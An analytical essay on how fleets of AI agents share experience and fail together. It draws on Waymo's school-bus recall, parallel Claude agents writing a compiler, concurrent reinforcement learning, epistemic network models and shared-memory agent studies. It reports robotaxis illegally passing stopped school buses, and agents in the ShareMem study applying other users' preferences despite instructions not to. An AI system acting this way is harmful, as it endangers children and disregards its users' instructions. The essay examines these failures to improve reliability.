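
Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of its cars that passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation that month, prompted by media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October Waymo decided to release the fix ahead of its next regular update. It sent out the fix in steps between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first incident. The company knew of twelve citations linked to the flaw, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

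The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. Some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, because the rollout lasted until the 17th, but that can't explain the incidents in January. By then the district had documented 23 with cameras mounted on its buses, and a spokesman told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one on 12 January, when a Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up children.

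In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is not public and stresses that such a review is not a finding.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The flawed release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the review opened about fifty weeks later. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85% of them would have come after the fix. If the actual share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by about 73%, even though the fleet was growing. These figures are rough because they don't account for school holidays, and the regulator hasn't given the exact share. The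 fix didn't end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is some evidence of progress, but violations don't always lead to citations. The first known incident, on 22 September, led to none, according to Waymo's own filing. Bus-mounted cameras in every city where Waymo operates would provide a much better count of violations.

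The later incidents may not share the original cause. HeadTopics describes one in January in which a car stopped behind a school bus, then moved off after a remote operator wrongly confirmed that no children were present. An update that changes how the car ranks its priorities can't correct an operator's mistake. Judging whether shared learning failed requires sorting the incidents by cause, which NHTSA's review is supposed to do.

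While the causes were uncertain, Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. Austin's school district asked for this in the autumn of 2025 and was still asking in January. Waymo had restricted its fleet within a day after the flood, so not doing the same near schools is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, although avoiding schools would have meant losing more trips than avoiding floods. According to Axios, Waymo argued that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do.

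### The crash record

Waymo also claims that, across all its driving, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was 13 times safer than human drivers when measured by crashes involving pedestrians, based on data the company collected over 170 million driverless miles.

Both comparisons rest on Waymo's own figures, and their results depend on which human drivers and roads the company uses as a benchmark. The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. The falling rate supports a claim that the cars are getting safer, but it doesn't compare them with human drivers.

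The recalls don't refute Waymo's claim, because most of the incidents behind them involved no collision and so hardly affect crash statistics. A trip without a crash counts as safe in those statistics, even if the car drove through a work zone or blocked a fire engine during a power cut. The recall filings also record dangerous behaviour that happened to cause no harm.

A robotaxi fleet could have a low crash rate, even with every crash counted, and still be prone to rare fleet-wide failures. Suppose human drivers would have 400 serious crashes a year over the distance the fleet covers, and the robotaxis have 20, which is 95% fewer. Suppose also that once every ten years, on average, a shared flaw causes 100 more in a single day. The long-run average rises from 20 to 30 a year, still 92.5% below the human figure. Even a year with such a failure would have 120 crashes, far fewer than the 400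 expected from human drivers.

The robotaxis therefore do less total harm in this example. But the hundred crashes happen on one day, and if they are all in one city, ambulances and hospitals will have far more trouble handling them than the same number spread over a decade. The operator may also see no warning in its statistics. If the chance of such a day is one in ten each year, a fleet has a 73% chance of going three years without one.

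## Parallel agents that all try the same thing

Waymo's cars repeated one another's mistakes until engineers intervened. Agents working in parallel on one project can also repeat one another's correct work, and then adding agents costs money without speeding up the project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

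No agent was in charge of the others. Each one usually picked the most obvious remaining problem and claimed it by writing a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the system that merged their changes, forced the second to choose another. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile.

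The agents got stuck when they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Because compiling the kernel is one giant task, all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote each other's changes, so they got no further than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already compiled the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, an agent could switch more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents now found different bugs in different files.

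Suppose the agents' compiler mishandles 20 of the kernel's files, and each agent tests a random 5% of all files. Each agent will get one mishandled file on average, and two given agents have only about a 5% chance of sharing one. But some bugs appear only when the compiler handles two files together, and an agent's random selection will include a given pair only once in 400 draws. Carlini needed an additional search to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

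He also gave some agents permanent roles, such as removing duplicate code, which language models often write, or improving the compiler's speed. His account covers one project and doesn't measure how much time the new division of work saved. The approach also relied on an existing compiler that gave the right answer, and most projects don't have an equivalent.

### Same data, same choice

Researchers in concurrent reinforcement learning study a more general form of this problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the concurrent version, many agents learn in the same kind of environment at the same time and pool their observations. If they all apply the same fixed rule to the same data, they all make the same choice, so they duplicate one another's experiments, which pooling is supposed to prevent.

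Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, set out three requirements for a group of agents to explore efficiently. Adaptivity means agents use new data, including other agents' data, as soon as it arrives. Commitment means an agent sticks with a plan that takes several steps to reveal anything. Diversity means the agents divide the open questions among themselves.

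In one simulation by Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, each agent in effect chooses one of ten corridors with an unknown prize at the end, and can't switch after entering. The expected prize is zero in every corridor, but the uncertainty is slightly larger for each successive one, with a standard deviation of 10.44 for the ninth and 10.49 for the tenth. Under optimism, a common reinforcement learning rule that picks the option with the highest plausible value, this small difference is enough to send every agent down the tenth corridor until reports come back. Agents that haven't yet set off then try the ninth. The researchers measured regret, the average shortfall from the best possible reward. Optimistic agents needed a group of 100,000 to match the regret of 100 agents that chose with some randomness.

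But randomness can also keep an agent from sticking to one direction. In a second simulation, agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 points. One end gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100, but the agents don't know which is which, and each step along the way carries a penalty of 1. An agent that makes a new guess before every step keeps reversing direction. After its 150 moves, it is typically about a dozen points from where it started, while the ends are about 50 away. Adding more of these agents didn't reduce the average regret. Optimistic agents all went the same way but still did well, because reaching either end reveals the value of both.

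### Seed sampling

In seed sampling, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution, each agent draws its random numbers once and keeps them. For options with independent, normally distributed values, it works as follows.

1. The agents share an estimate of each option c, with a mean μ_c and a standard deviation σ_c.
2. At the start, each agent k draws a random number z_{k,c} for every option from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers are its seed, and they never change.
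3. Before acting, the agent calculates its own value for each option, μ_c + σ_c z_{k,c}.
4. It takes the best action according to those values and reports the result.
5. Everyone's results update the shared estimates, and the agent returns to step 3.

In the corridor example, σ starts at about 10. Suppose an agent's two highest random numbers are 1.5 for corridor 3 and 0.9 for corridor 7. It values these corridors at about 15 and 9, so it plans to take corridor 3. Before it sets off, another agent reports a prize of −4 there. A single report is accurate to within about 1, so μ for corridor 3 becomes about −4 and σ about 1. The first agent now values corridor 3 at −4 + 1.5, or −2.5, and takes corridor 7 instead.

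The agent changed its plan because of new data and would otherwise have kept going to corridor 3. Other agents have different seeds, so they were already heading elsewhere. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and the seeds matter less, so the agents agree once they have enough data to identify the best corridor.

In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step route through a random network of 100 points. Optimistic agents had 49.9% more total regret than agents with seeds, and agents that drew new random numbers at every step had 191% more.

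*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extended the method to environments too large for a table of estimates. Each agent adds its own fixed random noise to the rewards in the shared records and trains its own model on the result, so the agents learn slightly different things from the same history. In a task where agents had to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it, groups with seeds improved quickly as agents were added. Groups whose method lacked adaptivity, commitment or diversity improved much more slowly or not at all.

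These results come from simulations, several of which Dimakopoulou and Van Roy designed to expose particular weaknesses, and they had no general theory of how efficient seed sampling is. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the method also assumes identical environments for all agents. An invoice agent that serves a hospital may need different habits from one that serves a builder. To explore, an agent with a seed also sometimes takes an action that looks worse based on the shared data, which is acceptable for a research program but not for a robotaxi near a school bus.

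Carlini's compiler project used fixed random numbers in a simpler way. Agents could quickly test against a random 1% or 10% of the test suite. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents, so together the agents covered the suite.

### Giving language-model agents different directions

Language models already choose words with some randomness, but this resembles the agents that guessed afresh at every step. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) argue that raising the temperature varies an agent's words but not the whole actions it considers. In their method, the model proposes several complete actions, and a program scores each one by the probability the model assigns it, then picks one with an adjustable amount of randomness. In a set of text-based games, this raised the score of a small model,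 Qwen 2.5 7B, from 31.43% to 45.5%. They tested single agents, so the result doesn't show whether a group of agents would try different things.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes work by Arumugam and Griffiths on posterior sampling, the single-agent method that seed sampling extends. Their language-model agent kept a written summary of what it knew and what it was still unsure of, guessed how the environment might work, and acted on that guess. It explored efficiently in tasks such as the word game Wordle. The method could be adapted to a fleet by having each agent keep a different guess until the evidence contradicted it.

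*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a test at Anthropic that came close to this. Teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents researched how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had trained on the correct labels. The agents worked separately but shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code.

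Each agent on one team received its own research direction, which Anthropic says was deliberately vague. For example, one agent's prompt suggested tools for examining a model's inner workings, and another's suggested giving some training data more weight. The other team received no separate directions. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, reaching 0.97 in five days. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods.

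Wen and colleagues also had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy of each team's ideas,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents on nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits, and nine agents on the same one have an entropy of 0. The team without directions quickly gathered around a few families, such as self-training, while the other team stayed spread out.

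The entropy result is unsurprising, since agents told to start in different places will probably do so. The difference in scores matters more, but it comes from one team of each kind, so luck could explain some of it. The confidence intervals for entropy are calculated as if the nine agents were independent, although they read the same forum.

Newer models also converge when they aren't assigned directions. In *Athanor* (2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents spent 104 hours trying to improve a small open model. Within the first hour, all four had built their training data mainly on the same public collection, which made up 76–87% of each agent's publicly sourced examples. They later tried two alternatives and dropped each after one round of experiments because the scores were lower. The agents never compared two data sources with everything else held constant, so they did not learn whether the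 collection was the best choice.

The team's final model still scored 66.1, close to the 66.4 of a version trained by the model's developer. Agents that started out alike had also become different enough that combining their models helped. The best model from a single agent's training scored 61.7, and averaging several agents' models, with some rescaling, raised the score to 65.5.

Agents can get their directions from a model instead of a person. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), a model drafts several distinct methods, then writes a solution for each. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), a small network learns from all the answers a model is writing in parallel and steers each one away from ideas the others already cover.

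Posting intentions in shared notes is less reliable. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that two agents working on an XML parser, a program that reads structured text files, duplicated each other's work on two features within 13 minutes. The first time, one agent had checked the shared log only at the start of its session, before the other submitted its version. The second time, one agent had posted an explicit claim, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note. The remedy in that case was to have an adviser assign the tasks. Carlini's claim files avoided the problem because git rejected a duplicate claim even if the second agent hadn't read the first.

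### When a group gives up too early

Agents that drop an idea after one round of experiments may drop the best one. Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time and the established one 50%, and an agent drops the new method if its first three attempts all fail. The agent then drops the better method with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. If ten agents test it separately, they all drop it with probability 0.064¹⁰, about one in a trillion. If one agent tests it and the other nine follow its report, all ten drop it with probability 0.064. In both cases, an average of 0.64 agents drop the better method.

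This example leaves out the main benefit of sharing, which is that pooled data give better estimates. Suppose instead that each of the ten agents tries the new method three times, and an agent drops it if fewer than half of the attempts it knows about succeeded. An agent that knows only its own three attempts drops the better method 35% of the time. If the agents pool all thirty attempts, this falls to 9.7%. But the chance that all ten drop it rises from about 0.003% to 9.7%, because they all now decide from the same data.

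Once all the agents have dropped the method, they collect no new data that could correct the mistake. Keeping one agent on it would usually be enough. If 13 of the first 30 attempts succeeded, that agent needs 52 successes in its next 100 attempts to bring the overall success rate back to 50%, and it has about a 96% chance of getting them.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Zollman studied this problem in groups of scientists, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. In the model, researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment that seems better, and only trials of the new one provide information about it.

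In his example, four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. It is better, but the two who favour it try it and both get slightly discouraging results. The probability of such a result is 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance that both get one is 0.16. After all four share their results, even the most confident researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, and nobody tries the treatment again. If she had known only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

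Zollman then simulated larger groups. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, and in a complete network each sees everyone's results. Complete networks settled on an answer much faster, but cycles chose the better treatment more often. Among all possible networks of up to six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable. A run of bad luck in a cycle discourages only a few researchers at first, and the others keep collecting data.

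In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) showed that strong initial opinions can also keep a group from settling too early. If researchers have both strong opinions and limited information, however, the group never agrees. Methods that keep a group varied therefore do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory for too long, as Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*

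### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. His simulations had compared a treatment that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, and in the version the paper tested, each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. The standard error of a success rate from 1,000 trials is about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the difference between the two treatments, so one round of results could easily mislead a researcher.

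The benefit of limiting communication shrank and then disappeared as the choice became easier. With ten researchers and a better treatment that succeeded 51% of the time, the cycle was less than 2 percentage points more accurate than the complete network. At 52.5% or higher, there was no difference. Larger groups also had less to gain, because they collected more data. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle chose correctly in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20, a delay few people would accept for such a small gain in accuracy.

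Zollman had written that the cycle's advantage held for any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this model, but over most of the range it was too small to detect. They recommend other ways to avoid settling too early that still let everyone use all the available results, such as keeping some researchers on the less promising option or requiring a minimum amount of data before dropping it.

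A large fleet that compares clearly different options therefore gains little from keeping its agents apart. The four research agents in *Athanor* were closer to the difficult cases, because a training job could take hours and they tried each alternative for only one round.

These models also assume that trials go wrong independently, but copies of a language model may all misapply a new method in the same way. If the correlation between attempts is 0.3, thirty pooled attempts are worth only about three independent ones by the formula for the effective number, and pooling loses most of its advantage.

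### Isolated copies and connected teams

Copies of a language model can try the same things even when they work separately. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six isolated agents looked for better ways to train a model, and five of them found the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. About a third of the experiments were duplicates. The isolated agents reached an error score of 0.9833, against 0.9777 for a system that shared results (lower is better). The comparison isn't entirely even, because the sharing system ran 71 different experiments and the isolated agents ran 50.

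In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), isolated agents also repeated one another. Almost half of their findings about genes overlapped substantially, and over time they concentrated on a few genes. Agents with a shared archive covered more genes and had no duplicates among their top 25 findings. Experts rated those findings as more novel and of higher quality.

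This is the opposite of what Zollman found, probably because the agents used shared results differently. The researchers in his model used others' results to decide which treatment was better, so they converged on the same one. An agent looking for new findings can use an archive to see what others have already covered and try something else.

Connected agents can also build on one another's progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), teams of identical agents with a shared workspace solved games that independent agents with the same resources per agent rarely or never solved.

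Independent agents can still reach different results. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight separate runs of one agent settled on five different groups of ideas and stayed with them, so each run mostly refined its early choice. The runs also levelled off at very different scores. An operator who starts eight runs and keeps the best one therefore benefits from the variety, but also pays for the other seven.

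Agents could also share results only some of the time. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which people in some groups saw one another's solutions only every third round. They explored on their own in the other rounds but still copied good solutions when they saw them. Groups that always saw one another's solutions explored too little.

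The pattern of connections may matter less for language models than it did for Zollman's researchers. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 language-model agents and found that how well connected the agents were didn't explain the outcome. Populations using four of the eight models tested confidently adopted false claims.

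## Agents that learn from one another's experience

Research agents on a shared forum work together on one problem, but agents in most fleets do separate jobs for separate people. The most useful thing one of these agents can pass on is often how a job went wrong. A shared memory passes this on by giving an agent text from other agents' tasks to read before or during its own.

### The path of one lesson

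*cq*, a post by Mozilla.ai about a shared store for coding agents, gives an example of such a lesson. A payment service refuses requests from programs that send too many in a short time. When it refuses a request, it still returns the code 200, which normally means success, and reports the error only in the text of the reply. Suppose one agent writes a program that sends 500 refunds through this service, which refuses 80 of them. A shared memory could then work as follows.

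1. Record the trajectory. Software saves the task, the agent's program, the requests and the replies.
2. Judge the outcome. The accounts show 420 refunds instead of 500, so the job failed.
3. Extract a lesson. A language model reads the trajectory and writes that this service can answer 200 to a request it has refused, so a program should read the text of each reply, and wait and try again if it mentions a rate limit.
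4. Remove private and local detail. The customers' names, the amounts and the access key come out. The name of the service stays in, because without it no other agent could tell when the lesson applies.
5. Store the lesson. Software compares it with existing lessons, then adds it, merges it with a similar one or replaces one that is out of date.
6. Retrieve it. The next day, another agent has to charge 2,000 subscriptions through the same service. It searches the store before writing any code and finds the lesson.
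7. Apply it. The second agent's program reads every reply and slows down when it reaches the limit, so all 2,000 charges go through.

In Mozilla.ai's system, the second agent can also confirm that the lesson worked, or flag it as stale if the service has changed.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to get wrong. Software that judged the refund job by its reply codes would count 500 successes and no failures to learn from. If the model's diagnosis was that the service loses requests at random, its advice might be to send every refund twice, and the next agent would pay some customers double.

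Step 4 involves choosing how much to share. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a kettle's location in one agent's own memory but shares the procedure of filling the kettle and then heating it. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent keep a detailed version of its lesson but leaves the task, the final answer and the full trajectory out of the shared copy. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates procedures from personal preferences. In its system, ShareMem, a coding agent can learn from a shared lesson to look up the user's naming convention, but it gets the convention itself from that user's own memory.

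A system also has to decide when a lesson is good enough to share. MemCo counts the episodes that support a lesson (n⁺) and those that contradict it (n⁻), with s as their sum, and calculates a cautious estimate of how often it holds:

W = [n⁺ + z²/2 − z√(n⁺n⁻/s + z²/4)] / (s + z²)

This is the lower end of a standard confidence interval for a proportion, with z = 1.645. A lesson enters the shared memory if W is at least 0.35. One supporting episode gives 0.27, which is too low. Two give 0.43, which is enough even if both come from the same agent, but two in favour and one against give only 0.25. The formula treats episodes as independent, although copies of one model may misread two episodes in the same way.

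Designers of a shared store must also decide, among other things, who may read each lesson. Mozilla.ai's later service, *cq exchange*, has private stores and a public one. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a store that also records where each lesson came from and which version is current.

### How much sharing added

The benefit of sharing has to be measured against an agent that keeps its own lessons, because some of the improvement over an agent without memory comes from remembering alone. The table includes a fourth system, from *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), built for small models on servers close to users. Its agents upload their trajectories to a larger model in the cloud, which writes advice and sends it back to all of them.

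| Test | Base model | Own memory only | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: steps on websites | Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| Hu and colleagues: deliveries, shops and travel | Qwen 3.6-27B | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| Li and colleagues: research questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Liao and colleagues: chores in unfamiliar rooms | Qwen3-32B | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Wang and colleagues: planning puzzles and text games | Mistral 7B | 3.0% | 6.5% |

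Sharing helped in all five tests, usually by 2 to 6 percentage points. The gain was largest in *MemCo*, where failures fell from about 10% to 2%. Four agents each collected experience in a different part of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and were then tested in rooms with new layouts. Notes about where things are don't help much in a new room, but knowing that a cloth needs washing before it is put away still helps. Agents with only the shared lessons already had a 97.1% success rate.

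The result depends on the base model, however. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, solved 55.6% of a set of planning problems with MemCo and 57.8% without any lasting memory.

GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with only its own lessons than without memory on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. It answered 48.2% of the 301 questions correctly without memory, 46.8% with only its own lessons, 50.8% with only shared ones and 52.2% with both. Li and colleagues write that local experience contributed more, but removing the shared lessons from the full system lowered the score by 5.3 points, while removing the local ones lowered it by only 1.3. The full system answered 157 questions correctly and the agent without memory 145, a difference that could be due to chance. All five rival memory methods they tested with Luna did worse than no memory. A strong model may already know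 most of what such lessons contain, so the lessons may distract it more than they help.

Li and colleagues also gave one agent lessons from two, four and eight contributors. Its average accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 40% with two contributors to 47% with four and 55% with eight. Each contributor had worked through 20 questions, so it is hard to tell whether the number of contributors or the total amount of experience mattered, but an operator who adds agents to a fleet will normally increase both.

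Another of their results is much weaker evidence than it looks. Agents attempted the same 165 questions three times and updated their memories after each attempt. The share of questions solved at least once rose from 56% after the first attempt to 75% after the third, compared with 52% for a single attempt without memory. But three independent attempts without memory, each with a 52% chance of success, would solve 89% of the questions at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some questions are hard every time, but a fair comparison still needs an agent without memory that also gets three attempts.

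The evidence for CoMIC is weaker still. Its improvement comes from one of the five tasks, a block-stacking puzzle with only ten instances, where success rose from 0% to 20%. On the other four tasks, average progress towards the goal fell from 13.8% without sharing to 11.9% with it. Adding a stronger agent, based on GPT-4 Turbo, brought it back up to 13.9%.

The comparison in *CoMIC* also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. An agent without the cloud tracks its current task but keeps no lessons for later ones, so part of the benefit may come from keeping lessons between tasks. Part may also come from the larger cloud model giving good advice. To separate these effects from the effect of sharing, Wang and colleagues would have needed a version in which the cloud model reviewed each agent's trajectories but sent the advice only to that agent.

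### When more shared lessons did not help

Hu and colleagues varied how much relevant experience each agent already had. They used the same human demonstrations but distributed them differently among 20 simulated users, and tested the agents on the same 252 tasks on recorded web pages. When no agent had experience with the website it was tested on, sharing raised the percentage of correct steps by 4.1 points. When about half of the tasks had a relevant demonstration in the agent's own memory, the gain was 1.3 points. When 99% did, sharing lowered the score by 0.1 points.

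A fleet therefore gains most from sharing when its agents have different experience. A hundred invoice agents that each serve one client may have a lot to learn from one another. If each has already handled every supplier's invoices, they have much less to pass on, although a newly started copy can still benefit from the others' lessons.

The demonstrations in that experiment came from people, whereas a working fleet mostly has records of its agents' own attempts. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with agents' attempts, including the wrong steps, the score with sharing fell from 46.6% to 40.7%. Sharing's advantage over an agent's own memory shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. This may be the paper's most important result for operators, because it suggests that sharing unfiltered attempts is hardly worth the effort.

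Filtering helps, but it leaves fewer attempts to learn from. In another test, agents started with empty memories and kept only attempts in which enough of the steps were correct. When at least half the steps had to be correct, about 190 attempts qualified for the shared pool and sharing added 0.7 points. When nearly every step had to be correct, only about 34 qualified, but sharing added 3.1 points. The advantage was larger mostly because agents without sharing did worse, since each had very few good attempts of its own to learn from. The shared pool still covered 15 websites at the end, compared with 7 for all the agents' separate memories combined.

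A larger pool of lessons didn't help either. Hu and colleagues used three groups of conversations to test whether coding agents follow instructions from earlier sessions. They compared a shared memory that a model kept editing with one that only added entries.

| Group | Entries, edited | Entries, only added | Score, edited | Score, only added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 462 | 69.3 | 62.7 |
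| B | 17 | 467 | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| C | 1 | 493 | 71.7 | 68.6 |

In group C, a shared memory with a single entry did better than one with 493. An agent received at most five lessons per task, and in a large pool several of those can be near copies of one another. But the version that only added entries also changed how agents maintained their own memories, and it wrote new lessons without looking at the old ones, so the difference in score can't all be due to the size of the shared pool.

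How a system presents its lessons can matter more than how many it has. MemCo chooses lessons that match the current state, the stage of the task and the goal, and drops any that conflict with what the agent sees. When Liao and colleagues instead put five local and five shared lessons into every prompt, success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 97.9% to 81.8%. Agents with only their own memories reached 89.6%, with less text from memory in the prompt.

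### Robots that pool experience through weights

Agents can also learn from one another through changes to the model itself. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots learning this way on five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone into its box. The robots all run one policy, a model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. People first trained it with demonstrations and corrections, then only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

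When a robot fails, software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure and searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. Training then draws more often on what the robots did at those moments. If one robot drops a charger while placing it in the box, for example, the policy trains more on how other robots placed theirs. The policy never imitates the failed movement. The robots then receive the updated weights and keep collecting experience.

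Average success over the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. For packing a phone, which takes two to three minutes, training with 96 robots cut failures from 25 in 120 trials to 2. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement was not limited to the machines that had supplied the data.

Shared experience helped only when there was enough of it and the training focused on moments similar to failures. With eight robots, success at packing phones and assembling stools fell below its level before the training. With 16 robots, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% before the training to 86.7%. It fell to 64.2% when the training instead gave all successful attempts equal weight. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data.

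*Learning While Deploying* (2026) reports that a single policy, trained on the experience of 16 robots and on human corrections, averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks. Robots that learn this way don't have to find the right note in time, but a faulty update can reach them all, as Waymo's school-bus release did.

### What has to go right

For a lesson to prevent a repeat, someone or something must notice the first failure and find its real cause. The lesson must also fit the next agent's situation and reach that agent in time. If each of these four conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, lessons prevent 0.8⁴, or 41%, of repeats. At 90% each, they prevent 66%.

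Failures are much easier to notice in these experiments than at work. Benchmarks come with correct answers, and operators labelled every attempt by the robots. A company with a hundred invoice agents may learn of a wrong payment date only weeks later, when a supplier complains. CoMIC doesn't need a correct answer, because the cloud model rates its confidence in its own review of a trajectory. The system subtracts 0.1 from that rating if the trajectory is very short and another 0.1 if the model needed a second try, and it accepts reviews of weak agents' work if the result is at least 0.75. It can therefore accept a wrong review if the model's confidence is high enough.

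Even when a failure is obvious, its cause may not be. XferAgent deals with this by tracking how tasks turn out after agents receive a lesson. If other agents had the lesson in their prompts for n tasks, and their outcome scores add up to z, its score is

(z + κu₀) / (n + κ)

where u₀ is the starting score and κ sets how much weight it has. In the household test, u₀ was 0.5 and κ was 2. A lesson that agents had seen in eight tasks, seven of them successful, would score (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8, while an untried lesson would score 0.5. Without this ranking, accuracy on the GAIA questions fell from 52.2% to 48.2%, the same as with no memory. The method is crude, though, because a lesson gets credit for every success, including tasks in which the agent ignored it.

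A lesson that is correct for one agent can be wrong for another. In one version of ShareMem, agents could see other users' preferences, labeled by user, and some agents applied them despite instructions not to copy them. Hu and colleagues confirmed this mistake in about 3.4% of failed tasks in which such preferences were visible, and in 10.7% for Google's Gemma on the coding test. A language model made these judgments, so the rates are approximate.

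Retrieval often fails because the agent describes its situation differently from the lesson. CoMIC files its advice by subgoal, and weak agents often planned subgoals that matched none of the entries, so they never received the advice they needed most. A shared store also doesn't help if agents don't write to it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents that depended on each other to finish a task. Pairs based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials with a shared store and never with private stores. Pairs based on Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded even with a shared store, because most of the agents wrote nothing in it.

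A shared memory can prevent agents from repeating a mistake, but it can't help when many agents make a new mistake at the same time. CoMIC's cloud model took 69 seconds on average to respond. With a delay like that, if a supplier's new invoice layout reaches a hundred agents within the same minute, all hundred can make the same mistake before any lesson about it exists.

### Average failures and joint failures

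The main results of all these studies are average success rates, which can improve even as a fleet becomes more likely to fail all at once. For example, in a fleet of a hundred agents, sharing memories might cut each agent's failure rate from 20% to 10% of tasks but raise the correlation ρ between their failures from 0.1 to 0.6.

| | Own memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per agent | 20% | 10% |
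| Correlation ρ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average failures per round | 20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of failures | 13 | 23 |
| Chance that two given agents both fail | 5.6% | 6.4% |

The average number of failures per round halves, but the number varies much more from round to round. Any two agents are slightly more likely to fail together than before, even though each fails half as often. A correlation below 0.6 can also make the number of failures vary more. At a failure rate of 10%, its standard deviation exceeds the old value once ρ passes about 0.19.

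Many patterns of failure fit these numbers. In a simple one, agents with separate memories have about 28 failures in 71% of rounds and none in the rest, while agents with shared memory have about 64 failures in 16% of rounds and none in the rest. If the company's staff can redo 40 jobs per round, they can almost always keep up when memories are separate. When memory is shared, they have nothing to redo in most rounds, but about 24 jobs remain undone in each round with failures.

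If redoing a job costs $50, sharing saves an average of $500 per round. But it also leaves an average of 3.75 jobs undone per round, so the company is worse off if each undone job costs more than about $133 extra.

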